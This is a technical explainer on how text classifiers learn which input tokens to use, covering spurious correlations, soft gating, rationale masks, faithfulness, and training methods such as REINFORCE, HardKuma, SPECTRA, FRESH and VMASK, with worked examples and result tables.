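# Learning which input tokens a text classifier should use: rationale selection, gating, masking and faithfulness

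## What does it mean for a classifier to select its input?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative to a film review. An ordinary neural classifier takes in the whole text and returns a label without showing which words decided it. Over the past decade, researchers have built classifiers that also learn which parts of the text to keep, weaken or hide. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed an early and influential design in which one module picks a few phrases from a review and another predicts the rating from those phrases alone. People can read the selected phrases to see what the prediction was based on. A classifier that ignores irrelevant words should also make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar text, but neither benefit is guaranteed.

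### From a review to a label

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The film review "lackluster performances" is treated here as two tokens, although many tokenizers would split a rare word like "lackluster" further. For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers, usually several hundred, called the token's embedding. A review of *l* tokens becomes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_l, and everything the classifier does afterwards is arithmetic on those vectors.

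The network combines the embeddings and produces one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two labels, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the positive score minus the negative score. Suppose *s* is a sum of one contribution per token, with −1 for "lackluster" and +2 for "performances". Then *s* = 1, and the classifier assigns this unfavourable review a probability of 0.73 of being positive. Real networks mix information across tokens, so the contributions do not add up this neatly, but the simplified example shows how a classifier can go wrong.

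*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) uses a few training reviews to show how a classifier could learn to put weight on "performances". Three positive reviews describe performances as excellent, exquisite or stunning, and the one negative review calls a movie horrible. In these reviews, "performances" predicts the positive label as well as "excellent" does, so training can lower the error by putting weight on either word. "Excellent" is a genuine token because it bears on the sentiment. "Performances" is a spurious token, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

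The same study measured the damage in an extreme case. It filtered Amazon reviews so that "book" appeared with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones, then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the result. Accuracy was 95.7% on test reviews with the same bias, but fell to 53.3%, close to chance, on reviews that contained these words without the association. A model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on those same reviews, so they were not hard to classify. Training on the filtered reviews also changed the nearest neighbours of "movie" in the embedding space from words such as "film" and "music" to words such as "flawed" and "disappointing".

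Natural data contain milder versions. In SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the name "Spielberg" occurs mostly in positive examples. But a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this directly in *UNMASK* by having a language model edit a suspicious pattern out of a text while preserving its meaning, then measuring how much the classifier's probability changed. Most of their work concerned MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that correlated with an MNLI label, BERT (an older relative of RoBERTa) relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern influenced neither model despite a very strong correlation, with an odds ratio of about 10.

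None of the 13 word patterns that could be tested on film reviews counted as an exploited shortcut. The patterns were sentiment words, which correlate with the label because the task is to classify sentiment, so the result doesn't show whether a classifier exploits non-sentiment words such as "Spielberg".

In-domain testing, in which the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, will not reveal a spurious token, because the correlation holds in both sets. Out-of-domain testing uses data from a different source or distribution, usually with no further training. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on sentences from SST and obtained an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) of 90.1 on held-out SST sentences. The same model scored 84.3 on IMDB's longer film reviews and 87.9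 on Yelp's business reviews. The drop in F1 varies considerably between pairs of datasets. A model trained on IMDB scored 91.1 on IMDB and 91.0 on Yelp, while one trained on Amazon reviews of digital music scored 70.6 on digital music and 61.2 on musical instruments.

New vocabulary, longer texts and a different mix of labels can also cause a drop of this kind, so spurious tokens may account for only part of it, or none. The filtered Amazon experiment isolates the cue much better, but it is artificial.

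### Three ways to intervene

A soft gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a token's embedding before the rest of the network processes it. In "lackluster performances", a well-trained gate might leave "lackluster" at 1 and reduce "performances" to 0.1, so the classifier still receives both tokens. The toy score becomes −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and the probability of "positive" falls from 0.73 to 0.31.

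In a select-then-predict model, a selector makes a hard choice about each token. It outputs a mask, a list with a 1 for each token to keep and a 0 for each token to drop, and the predictor receives only the tokens marked 1. For this review, the mask (1, 0) keeps only "lackluster", which gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. The kept tokens are called the rationale and are presented as the basis of the prediction. Usually the selector is trained without annotations showing which tokens are right, so it has to learn from the class labels. Some designs train the selector and predictor together. Others train them one after the other, an arrangement that *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024) calls a pipeline.

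Terms in this literature can mislead because their meanings vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder", but the survey by Mendez Guzman and colleagues uses "encoder" for the selector.

When words are masked only during training, the finished classifier can still use the whole input. The trainer hides "performances" in some or all of the favourable training reviews, so the model has to reduce its error using "excellent", "exquisite" and "stunning". If training has brought the contribution of "performances" down from 2 to 0.3, the toy score for the whole review is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33. The trainer also needs a way to choose which words to hide. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* mentions masking as one use for its automatic detector of spurious tokens.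 Human annotators agreed with six of the detector's top ten candidates in SST-2 and five of ten in the Amazon reviews, so masking the whole list would hide some harmless words.

All three methods change what the classifier computes, whereas attribution methods take a finished model and estimate how much each token contributed to its output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words from a text and records the model's output for each altered copy. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. For the toy classifier, a good attribution method would correctly assign +2 to "performances" and −1 to "lackluster", but the classifier would still wrongly label the review positive, at 0.73.

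Attribution and selection can be combined. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a pipeline called FRESH, in which attribution scores from one model select the tokens and a second model trains only on those tokens. The attribution scores therefore change what the second model computes.

### Faithful and plausible

The tokens a method presents as the reason for a prediction can be judged on faithfulness and on plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Suppose that in the training review "The performances were excellent", the toy classifier gets +2 from "performances" and only +0.1 from "excellent". A faithful explanation would highlight "performances", even though most readers would find "excellent"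 more convincing.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME only approximates a model near one text, so its explanation is not conclusive, but these counts support it. The explanation was useful because its implausible choice of words revealed that the classifier would fail on other data.

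The reverse case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites work on predicting reoffending, college admission and credit, where an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender. Asking people to rate explanations would not catch this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. People's ratings measure plausibility, as does agreement with tokens that people have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

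### The data that recur

Much of the research uses reviews that carry several ratings. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 reviews from BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel (often called palate) and give an overall score. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a drinker praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and then describes an aroma of caramel, giving five stars for look and four for smell. The colour phrase is a correct rationale for the look rating but not for the smell rating. When a classifier predicts the rating for one aspect, the review's sentences about other aspects serve as distractors.

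Those distractors are also predictive. People who like how a beer smells tend to like how it looks, and Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between ratings. A model can therefore predict the look rating fairly well from text about smell. To reduce this problem, they selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated.

Researchers can check rationales against about 1,000 annotated beer reviews. Crowd workers agreed with McAuley and colleagues' own labels in only about 30% of cases. Two hired beer experts then labelled the same reviews with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their labels record which aspect each sentence discusses, so a selector can score well by picking any words from the right sentence, including words that do not determine the rating.

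The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor, and the usual aspects are location, cleanliness and service. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked annotators to mark the relevant words in 200 reviews per aspect, and did the same for three aspects of beer. In one of their hotel reviews, the guest calls the place nice and clean and likes the swimming pool but complains about public transport, and the review's label for location is negative. Papers on these datasets usually score a selector by the overlap between its tokens and the marked ones. A model can predict labels more accurately than another and still have lower overlap. *FR* (2022) reports that, on location, the design of Lei and colleagues predicted 97.5% of labels correctly with an overlap F1 of 47.1, while a newer variant predicted 93.5% correctly with an overlap F1 of 57.1. Each selected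 about 9% of the text.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with human rationales. The texts range from single sentences to full medical articles.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average tokens per text | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome, according to a trial report? | 7,958 | 4,761 | not measured |
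| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 6,363 | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 1,600 | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Do the sources support or refute a claim? | 97,957 | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a text true? | 24,029 | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 8,733 | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 911,938 | 16 | 0.74 |

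In several of these datasets, the original annotators marked only enough evidence to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete annotations for some of the test texts. On the other texts, a selector loses points when it selects good evidence that the annotators didn't mark.

### Two separate questions

One question about any of these methods is whether the model actually used the chosen tokens. Researchers usually test this by keeping only the rationale and checking whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency), or by deleting the rationale and checking whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness). Another question is whether choosing tokens makes the classifier more robust, which requires measuring accuracy on out-of-domain data or on texts with distracting material added.

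Showing which words a classifier read is a separate problem from making it rely on the right ones. Suppose a selector passed only "performances" from the two-word review to the predictor. Anyone could see exactly what the predictor had read, but the toy classifier would call the review positive with probability 0.88, a worse error than the full-text model's 0.73. Masking during training lowered the probability of a positive label to 0.33 in the same example, but it supplies no rationale.

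## How does a model learn to pick tokens without being told which ones matter?

A selector trained only on class labels has to learn from the predictor's errors. If the predictor does well on the tokens it receives, training makes the selector more likely to keep those tokens again. Lei and colleagues expressed this idea as a single loss to minimise. Several later methods use a version of that loss but minimise it differently, because ordinary gradient descent fails on a mask of zeros and ones.

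### The cost of a mask

In the design of Lei and colleagues, the selector gives every token a keep probability, and a random draw from these probabilities produces the mask. For a text with true rating y, a mask z = (z₁, …, z_l) costs

cost(z) = (ŷ(z) − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where ŷ(z) is the rating that the predictor estimates from the kept tokens. The squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term charges for every kept token, and without it the selector could simply pass on the whole review. The λ₂ term charges for every switch between kept and dropped, which favours phrases over scattered words.

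For example, the five-word sentence "pours a gorgeous ruby red" comes from a review that gives the beer's look five stars, or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02. (Lei and colleagues, whose reviews average 145 words, set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that.) With invented predictions, two possible masks compare as follows.

| Mask | Kept tokens | Predicted rating | Squared error | Token penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
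|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | gorgeous ruby | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | pours, gorgeous, red | 1.0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The scattered words give the better prediction, but the phrase has the lower cost.

Because the selector draws its masks at random, training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible masks, each weighted by its probability. Selector and predictor share this objective:

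minimise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E[cost(z)], with z drawn from p(z | x)

A five-word text has 2⁵ = 32 possible masks, so a computer can calculate the average exactly, but a 145-word review has about 4 × 10⁴³, so training has to approximate it.

### Why the gradient stops at the mask

Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the error. This works for the predictor, which does ordinary arithmetic on the tokens it receives, but it fails for the selector at the step that turns a score into a 0 or a 1.

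Suppose "ruby" has a score of 0.40 and the rule is to keep every token that scores above 0. Raising the score to 0.41 doesn't change the mask, so the prediction and the error stay the same too. The derivative is therefore zero and gives no information about whether the score should be higher or lower. At the threshold, the mask jumps and the derivative does not exist. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys the same problem in other models that make a discrete choice partway through, such as those that build a parse tree before predicting a label.

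The simplest way around this problem is the straight-through estimator. The model makes the hard choice when it computes a prediction, but computes the gradient as if the mask value were the score itself. This gradient is biased, meaning it is wrong even on average. Wu nevertheless reports that the trick works well in practice, for reasons researchers are still trying to establish.

### Learning from sampled masks: REINFORCE

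Lei and colleagues used the score-function estimator, better known as REINFORCE, which never sends a gradient through the mask. The expected cost is the sum of p(z) · cost(z) over all masks. Its derivative with respect to a selector parameter θ is the sum of cost(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ. Since ∂p/∂θ equals p · ∂log p/∂θ, this sum is itself an average over masks:

∂E[cost(z)]/∂θ = E[cost(z) · ∂log p(z)/∂θ]

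Training can therefore sample a few masks, measure the loss for each, and multiply that loss by the derivative of the mask's log-probability with respect to the selector's parameters. This works because only the log-probability has to be differentiated, and it varies smoothly with those parameters.

The estimate is correct on average but can be far off in any one update. If a token's keep probability p is the sigmoid of its score s, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the derivative of the log-probability with respect to s is z − p. Suppose every keep probability is 0.5 and the selector draws the two masks in the table. Both contain "gorgeous", so its estimated gradient is the average of 0.07 × 0.5 and 0.11 × 0.5, which is 0.045. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this update lowers the score of "gorgeous", the most useful word in the sentence. It also raises the score of "a", which neither mask kept.

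Over many draws such accidents cancel out. A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as a running average of past losses, from each new loss. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 0.09, the two masks' losses become −0.02 and +0.02. The updates to the scores of "gorgeous" and "a" then cancel, the score of "ruby" rises, and the scores of "pours" and "red" fall.

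The noise can be severe in real training. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained the REINFORCE design on SST with five random seeds and otherwise identical settings, keeping 20% of the tokens. The F1 scores ranged from 47 to 84, against 90 for the full-text model. These results came after a search over 20 settings of the two penalties, in which many runs selected the whole text or none of it. Adding a baseline doesn't reliably help. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) found that it raised the average F1 on SST from 76 to 78 but lowered it on hotel reviews from 66 to 56.

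Lei and colleagues got better results on beer reviews. For look, 96.3% of the words their selector kept were in sentences that annotators had labelled as being about look (a precision of 96.3%), and it kept 14% of the words. A baseline using attention weights, a network's internal weights on its input tokens, reached 80.6% while keeping 13%. For smell and palate, the selector kept 7% of the words, with precision of 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. They report the loss in accuracy only as a plot, for models that predict all the ratings together, and call the result close to the best full-text run.

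They also tried finding similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum, where the detail in long posts makes the problem hard to pick out. The system scored 54.6 using 11.6% of the words, 53.0 using the full body of the question, and 60.0 using the title alone. These scores are mean average precision, which measures how high the similar questions rank on a scale from 0 to 100. Selecting words removed some noise from the posts, but a title written by a person was still a better summary.

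### Relaxing the mask: Gumbel-softmax

REINFORCE treats the cost as a number from a black box, although the predictor could supply much more detailed information. A relaxation makes use of it by letting mask values fall between 0 and 1 during training. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise g to a token's score s, divides by a setting τ called the temperature, and applies the sigmoid:

m = sigmoid((s + g) / τ)

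The noise comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the selector, so for any given draw, m changes smoothly with s. The predictor multiplies the token's embedding by m, and ordinary gradients flow back to the score.

Lowering the temperature moves m closer to 0 or 1, but values near 0 and 1 give a weak training signal. If s is 0.4 and g is 0.3, a temperature of 1 gives m = 0.67, and a small rise in the score raises m by 0.22 times as much. At a temperature of 0.1, m is 0.999, but the factor falls to 0.009 and the gradient nearly vanishes. The values also never reach exactly 0, so during training the predictor still receives a scaled-down copy of every token that the selector is supposed to drop.

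Guerreiro and Martins found that the relaxation did not eliminate instability. With 15% of each hotel review kept, the average F1 rose from 66 with REINFORCE to 83 with the relaxation, but individual runs with the relaxation ranged from 73 to 92. On SST, with 20% kept, the average fell from 76 with REINFORCE to 70 with the relaxation.

### Exact zeros with usable gradients: HardKuma

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, built a distribution that produces exact zeros and ones with substantial probability and still passes gradients. It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, control its shape, and the selector outputs a pair of them for each token. One mask value takes three steps:

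1. Draw a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
2. Stretch the result beyond both ends of the range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Clip it, so that everything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, so the token's mask value is 0. A draw of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes the same stretching and clipping of Gumbel-softmax samples, which Bastings and colleagues adapted.

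A clipped value passes no gradient from the predictor, since moving t from −0.057 to −0.050 still gives 0. The predictor's gradient reaches the selector only through draws that land between 0 and 1. The penalties need no sampling, because the probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, 1 − (1 − cᵃ)ᵇ, where c = 0.1/1.2 for this stretch. In the example it is 0.157, so a selector with these settings for all five words of the beer sentence would keep 5 × 0.843, or about 4.2 tokens on average. Training can differentiate that average directly.

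The formula also lets the user choose what share of the text to keep. Lei and colleagues had to guess a λ₁ and see how much text the model kept. Bastings and colleagues set a target share, and training raises the penalty weight while the model keeps too much text and lowers it while the model keeps too little. On beer reviews they hit targets of 13%, 7% and 7% for look, smell and palate, with precision of 98.1%, 96.8% and 89.8%. On the five-class version of SST, with about 40% of the text kept, test accuracy was 45.8%, against 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for the full-text model. Annotators had rated most of the dropped words as neutral.

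The trained model can still assign fractional values to tokens. At test time, each token gets the most likely of three outcomes (zero, one or a value in between), and if a value in between is most likely, the token gets its expected value. With a = b = 0.5, the probability of a value between zero and one is 64%.

HardKuma can work well but needs careful tuning, and later results with it conflict. On SST, Jain and colleagues obtained an F1 of only 60, while Guerreiro and Martins obtained 80. Jain and colleagues used BERT with most of its layers frozen, and they suspected that zeroed embeddings disturb such a network. They also kept the original settings without searching for better ones and forced the rationale to a fixed length at test time. Guerreiro and Martins used smaller recurrent networks, tuned the method carefully and kept its own test-time rule, which they found critical. Even so,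 some of their runs on beer reviews selected no tokens.

### Solving for the best mask: SPECTRA

SPECTRA removes the random draw altogether. The selector scores the tokens, and an optimisation step inside the network finds the best mask under a limit on length. For token scores s, a bonus r for keeping neighbours together and a budget of B tokens, the problem is to

maximise Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁, subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B

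Suppose the five words of the beer sentence score 0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, with a budget of two tokens and a bonus of 0.2 for selecting adjacent words. "Gorgeous" and "red" have the highest scores and total 1.5. "Gorgeous" and "ruby" total 1.4, but they are adjacent, so the bonus raises their total to 1.6 and makes them the better choice. An algorithm can find the best mask without trying every one by moving through the sentence and keeping count of the tokens selected so far.

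This solution is still a hard choice with a zero derivative. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) provides a way to solve such constrained problems inside a network and pass gradients through the answer. The method lets each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and subtracts ½ Σ zᵢ² from the total. For a single token with score s and no bonus or budget, maximising sz alone gives z = 1 for any positive score, whereas maximising sz − ½z² gives z = s for scores between 0 and 1, so a slightly higher score yields a slightly higher mask value. Negative scores still give exactly 0. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which makes the quadratic term negligible and brings the mask back to zeros and ones.

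The comparison used the same recurrent networks for every method, with five seeds each. The table gives the average F1, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last column is the mean squared error on beer look ratings, where lower is better. For REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax, the table shows the version that keeps the highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | Share kept: SST / hotels / beer | SST F1 | Hotel location F1 | Beer look error |
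|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 100% | 83 (82–83) | 87 (86–88) | 0.019 |
| REINFORCE | 20 / 15 / 10% | 76 (71–80) | 66 (62–69) | 0.018 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 20 / 15 / 10% | 78 (76–80) | 56 (34–64) | 0.019 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 20 / 15 / 10% | 70 (67–72) | 83 (73–92) | 0.026 |
| HardKuma | 15 / 9 / 8% on average | 80 (80–81) | 90 (88–92) | 0.019 |
| Sparsemax attention | 17 / 3 / 11% on average | 82 (81–83) | 89 (87–92) | 0.019 |
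| SPECTRA | at most 20 / 15 / 10% | 80 (79–81) | 91 (90–92) | 0.017 |

Sparsemax is a simpler deterministic method that turns scores into weights summing to one, many of them exactly zero. It predicts about as well as SPECTRA but has no budget, so the user can't choose the length of the rationale. Fusedmax, a related method that favours runs of adjacent words, kept between 14% and 100% of the text on SST, depending on the seed.

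On hotels, SPECTRA scored above the full-text model, but the test set has only 200 reviews, so four points is about eight reviews. The loss on SST is easier to explain, because its sentences average 17 words and a budget of a fifth leaves only three or four. When Guerreiro and Martins cut the budget to 5%, F1 on SST dropped to 73, while on the much longer IMDB reviews it stayed at 90, the same as with full text. These figures come from a single seed. The optimisation is also slow, taking 600 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) on IMDB, against 120 for REINFORCE or HardKuma.

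### A prior on how much to keep: the information bottleneck

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, control length through the penalty itself. The information-bottleneck principle calls for a compressed version of the input that says as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. They apply it to masks over whole sentences and derive this objective:

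minimise E[−log q(y | kept text)] + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

The expectation is the usual classification loss, averaged over sampled masks, and q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. In the other term, pⱼ is the keep probability of sentence j, and π is the prior, a fixed guess at the share of sentences that matter. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single keep-or-drop choice it is

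KL(p ‖ π) = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2, the penalty is zero for a sentence whose keep probability is also 0.2. At 0.9 the penalty is 1.15, so the selector should assign a probability that high only if keeping the sentence lowers the classification loss by more than β × 1.15. At 0.01 the penalty is 0.18. This penalty pulls probabilities towards π from both sides, whereas a penalty on the number of kept tokens pushes them all towards zero.

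Paranjape and colleagues compared the divergence with a count penalty that applies only above the target share. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, the selector kept 4% of the sentences with the count penalty and 22% with the divergence. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, it kept 11% and 26%. The divergence also gave higher accuracy on all five ERASER tasks they tried.

The prior π therefore sets the average length of the rationale during training, and β sets how heavily departures from π are penalized relative to prediction loss. The control is stricter at test time, when the model keeps exactly the top fraction π of the sentences in every text, so a review with one decisive sentence gets as long a rationale as a review of the same length with ten. Neither π nor β specifies which sentences to select. One negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* began with praise for the original film, and the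 model classified it as positive based on sentences like those.

The method samples its masks with Gumbel-softmax because Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable. It lost 4.8 points on FEVER, 4.7 on MultiRC, 7.0 on Movie Reviews and 5.8 on Evidence Inference, but only 0.4 on BoolQ. On beer reviews, the squared error rose from 0.015 to 0.016. The objective also works for single words, and *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) later used it to select tokens in beer and hotel reviews.

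### Training the parts separately: FRESH

Jain and colleagues avoided the gradient problem by never training the selector on the predictor's errors. Their pipeline, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train a full-text model on the labels, and use it to score every token. They tried two kinds of score: the attention that BERT's summary position pays to each token, and the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding.
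2. Turn the scores into a mask, by keeping either the k highest-scoring tokens or the span of k adjacent tokens with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the kept tokens alone, and use only this classifier for predictions.

In the beer sentence, scores of 0.2, −0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 with k = 2 would select "gorgeous red" under the top-k rule and "gorgeous ruby" under the span rule. The scores don't have to describe the full-text model faithfully, because the new classifier receives only the tokens they select.

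The next table compares the results with those of the information-bottleneck selector. Each cell gives the share of text kept, the F1 score and, in brackets, the full-text score from the same study.

| Dataset | Information bottleneck (sentences) | FRESH (tokens or spans) |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 40%: 84.0 (91.0) | 30%: 94 (95) |
| MultiRC | 25%: 62.1 (66.8) | 20%: 67 (68) |
| Evidence Inference | 20%: 46.3 (52.1) | 10%: 68 (73) |
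| FEVER | 20%: 84.7 (89.5) | not tested |
| BoolQ | 20%: 65.2 (65.6) | not tested |
| SST | not tested | 20%: 81 (90) |
| AGNews (news topics) | not tested | 20%: 91 (94) |

FRESH loses less accuracy on all three shared datasets while keeping less text, but the studies prepared the data differently. For Evidence Inference, Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts of the trial reports. Paranjape and colleagues used word matching to cut each article to one passage, and only about half of those passages contained the annotated evidence. The FRESH column also shows the best of four variants on each test set, which slightly overstates its performance.

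A loss of one point on Movie Reviews is less impressive than it looks, because almost any third of a long review reveals its sentiment, so a selector can do well without being precise. Jain and colleagues found that people identified the sentiment correctly 92% of the time from spans FRESH had chosen, and 84% of the time from randomly chosen spans of the same length.

The main advantage of FRESH is stability. Its best variant on SST scored between 80 and 82 over five seeds. The best REINFORCE run scored 84, higher than any FRESH run, so joint training can find better tokens when it succeeds. If the new classifier fails because a word is missing, FRESH has no way to train the selector to include it. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not readily show why it chose a particular rationale.

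### One model in every role: self-training

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) replaces a three-network design with a single transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs. In the three-network design, a selector chooses tokens, a predictor guesses the label from them, and a complement predictor tries to guess the label from the tokens that the selector dropped. If the complement predictor succeeds, the selector has missed some evidence. The single transformer returns a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each pair of token and possible class.

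Each training step runs the text through the model twice. The first pass uses the whole text and the usual classification loss. The token scores for the correct class are then used to make two altered texts. In the first, each token's embedding is moved towards that of an empty filler token in proportion to how low its score is. In the second, the high-scoring tokens are moved instead. The second pass classifies both altered texts. Training rewards scores that let the model still predict the correct class from the first altered text but lead it to give that class a low probability on the second.

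Training on the altered texts updates only the scores. The classifier itself learns from complete texts, so the scores have to reflect what it already does. Because fading is gradual, gradients pass through it directly, without sampling or REINFORCE.

Each word also adds part of its weight to nearby words, which produces phrases without a penalty for switching between selected and unselected words. The model learns how far this influence spreads for each word, and training pulls that width towards a typical value. At that value, a word adds 72% of its weight to the next word, 26% to the one after that and 5% to the third.

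The model was no less accurate than a standard classifier. On Movie Reviews it scored an F1 of 97.5, against 96.5 for the standard classifier and 93.0 for a select-then-predict model in the style of Lei and colleagues. On INAS, a set of invasion biology abstracts labelled by the hypothesis they address, the scores were 77.7, 77.6 and 75.3, in the same order. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gains over the standard classifier to chance variation between runs. Movie Reviews has 199 test texts, so one point corresponds to about two reviews.

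This classifier reads every token, so these figures don't measure how much discarding text hurts prediction. Its token scores also have no fixed budget. The classifier never predicts from fragments, but there is no guarantee that its prediction came only from the highlighted words. Training takes longer because it needs a second pass and the scores converge more slowly than the classifier, but the finished model produces its label and token scores in a single pass.

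## What does a soft gate on token embeddings do, and what does it let through?

A soft gate scales a token's embedding instead of keeping or dropping the token entirely, so ordinary gradient descent can train it along with the classifier, without the workarounds that hard masks need. But a scaled-down token is still in the input. Depending on the next layer, a gate of 0.1 can leave the classifier with almost exactly the same values it would have had without a gate.

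### The gate and its loss

In the simplest design, a small network takes a token's embedding e and returns

g = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The classifier then receives g·e instead of e, and every token shares the same w and b. The classification loss alone gives the gates little reason to close, so training adds a penalty:

loss = −log q(y | g₁e₁, …, g_l e_l) + β Σ penalty(gₜ)

As in the previous section, the penalty can apply to the size of each gate (a sparsity penalty) or to its distance from a prior value (an information penalty).

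*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) introduces VMASK, which uses an information penalty and a gate that is the probability of keeping a word. During training, the model draws an approximate 0 or 1 for each word, using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. At test time it multiplies the word's embedding by the probability, so the finished classifier has a soft gate. Chen and Ji compare this to dropout, which zeroes random parts of the input during training, but VMASK learns a separate dropout rate for each word. The gate depends only on the word's embedding, so "performances" gets the same gate in every review.

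The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, with a prior of 0.5. It is zero for a gate of 0.5 and 0.37 for a gate of 0.1 or 0.9. The gate for a word that doesn't affect the prediction therefore drifts towards 0.5, not 0. Consistent with this, in a recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, the top sentiment words had gates above 0.8, while the ten most frequent words had gates around 0.5. The embeddings of those frequent words still reach the model, scaled down by about half.

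### What VMASK gained

Chen and Ji added VMASK to a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT. Each cell gives the test accuracy without VMASK, then with it.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.06 → 90.10 | 88.39 → 90.07 | 91.80 → 93.04 |
| SST, five classes | 46.32 → 48.92 | 43.84 → 44.12 | 53.43 → 54.53 |
| SST-2 | 85.50 → 85.78 | 83.74 → 84.35 | 92.25 → 92.26 |
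| Yelp | 94.32 → 94.53 | 95.06 → 95.41 | 96.42 → 96.80 |
| AG News (topics) | 91.30 → 91.60 | 91.03 → 92.19 | 93.59 → 94.24 |
| TREC (question types) | 92.40 → 93.02 | 90.40 → 90.80 | 96.40 → 97.00 |
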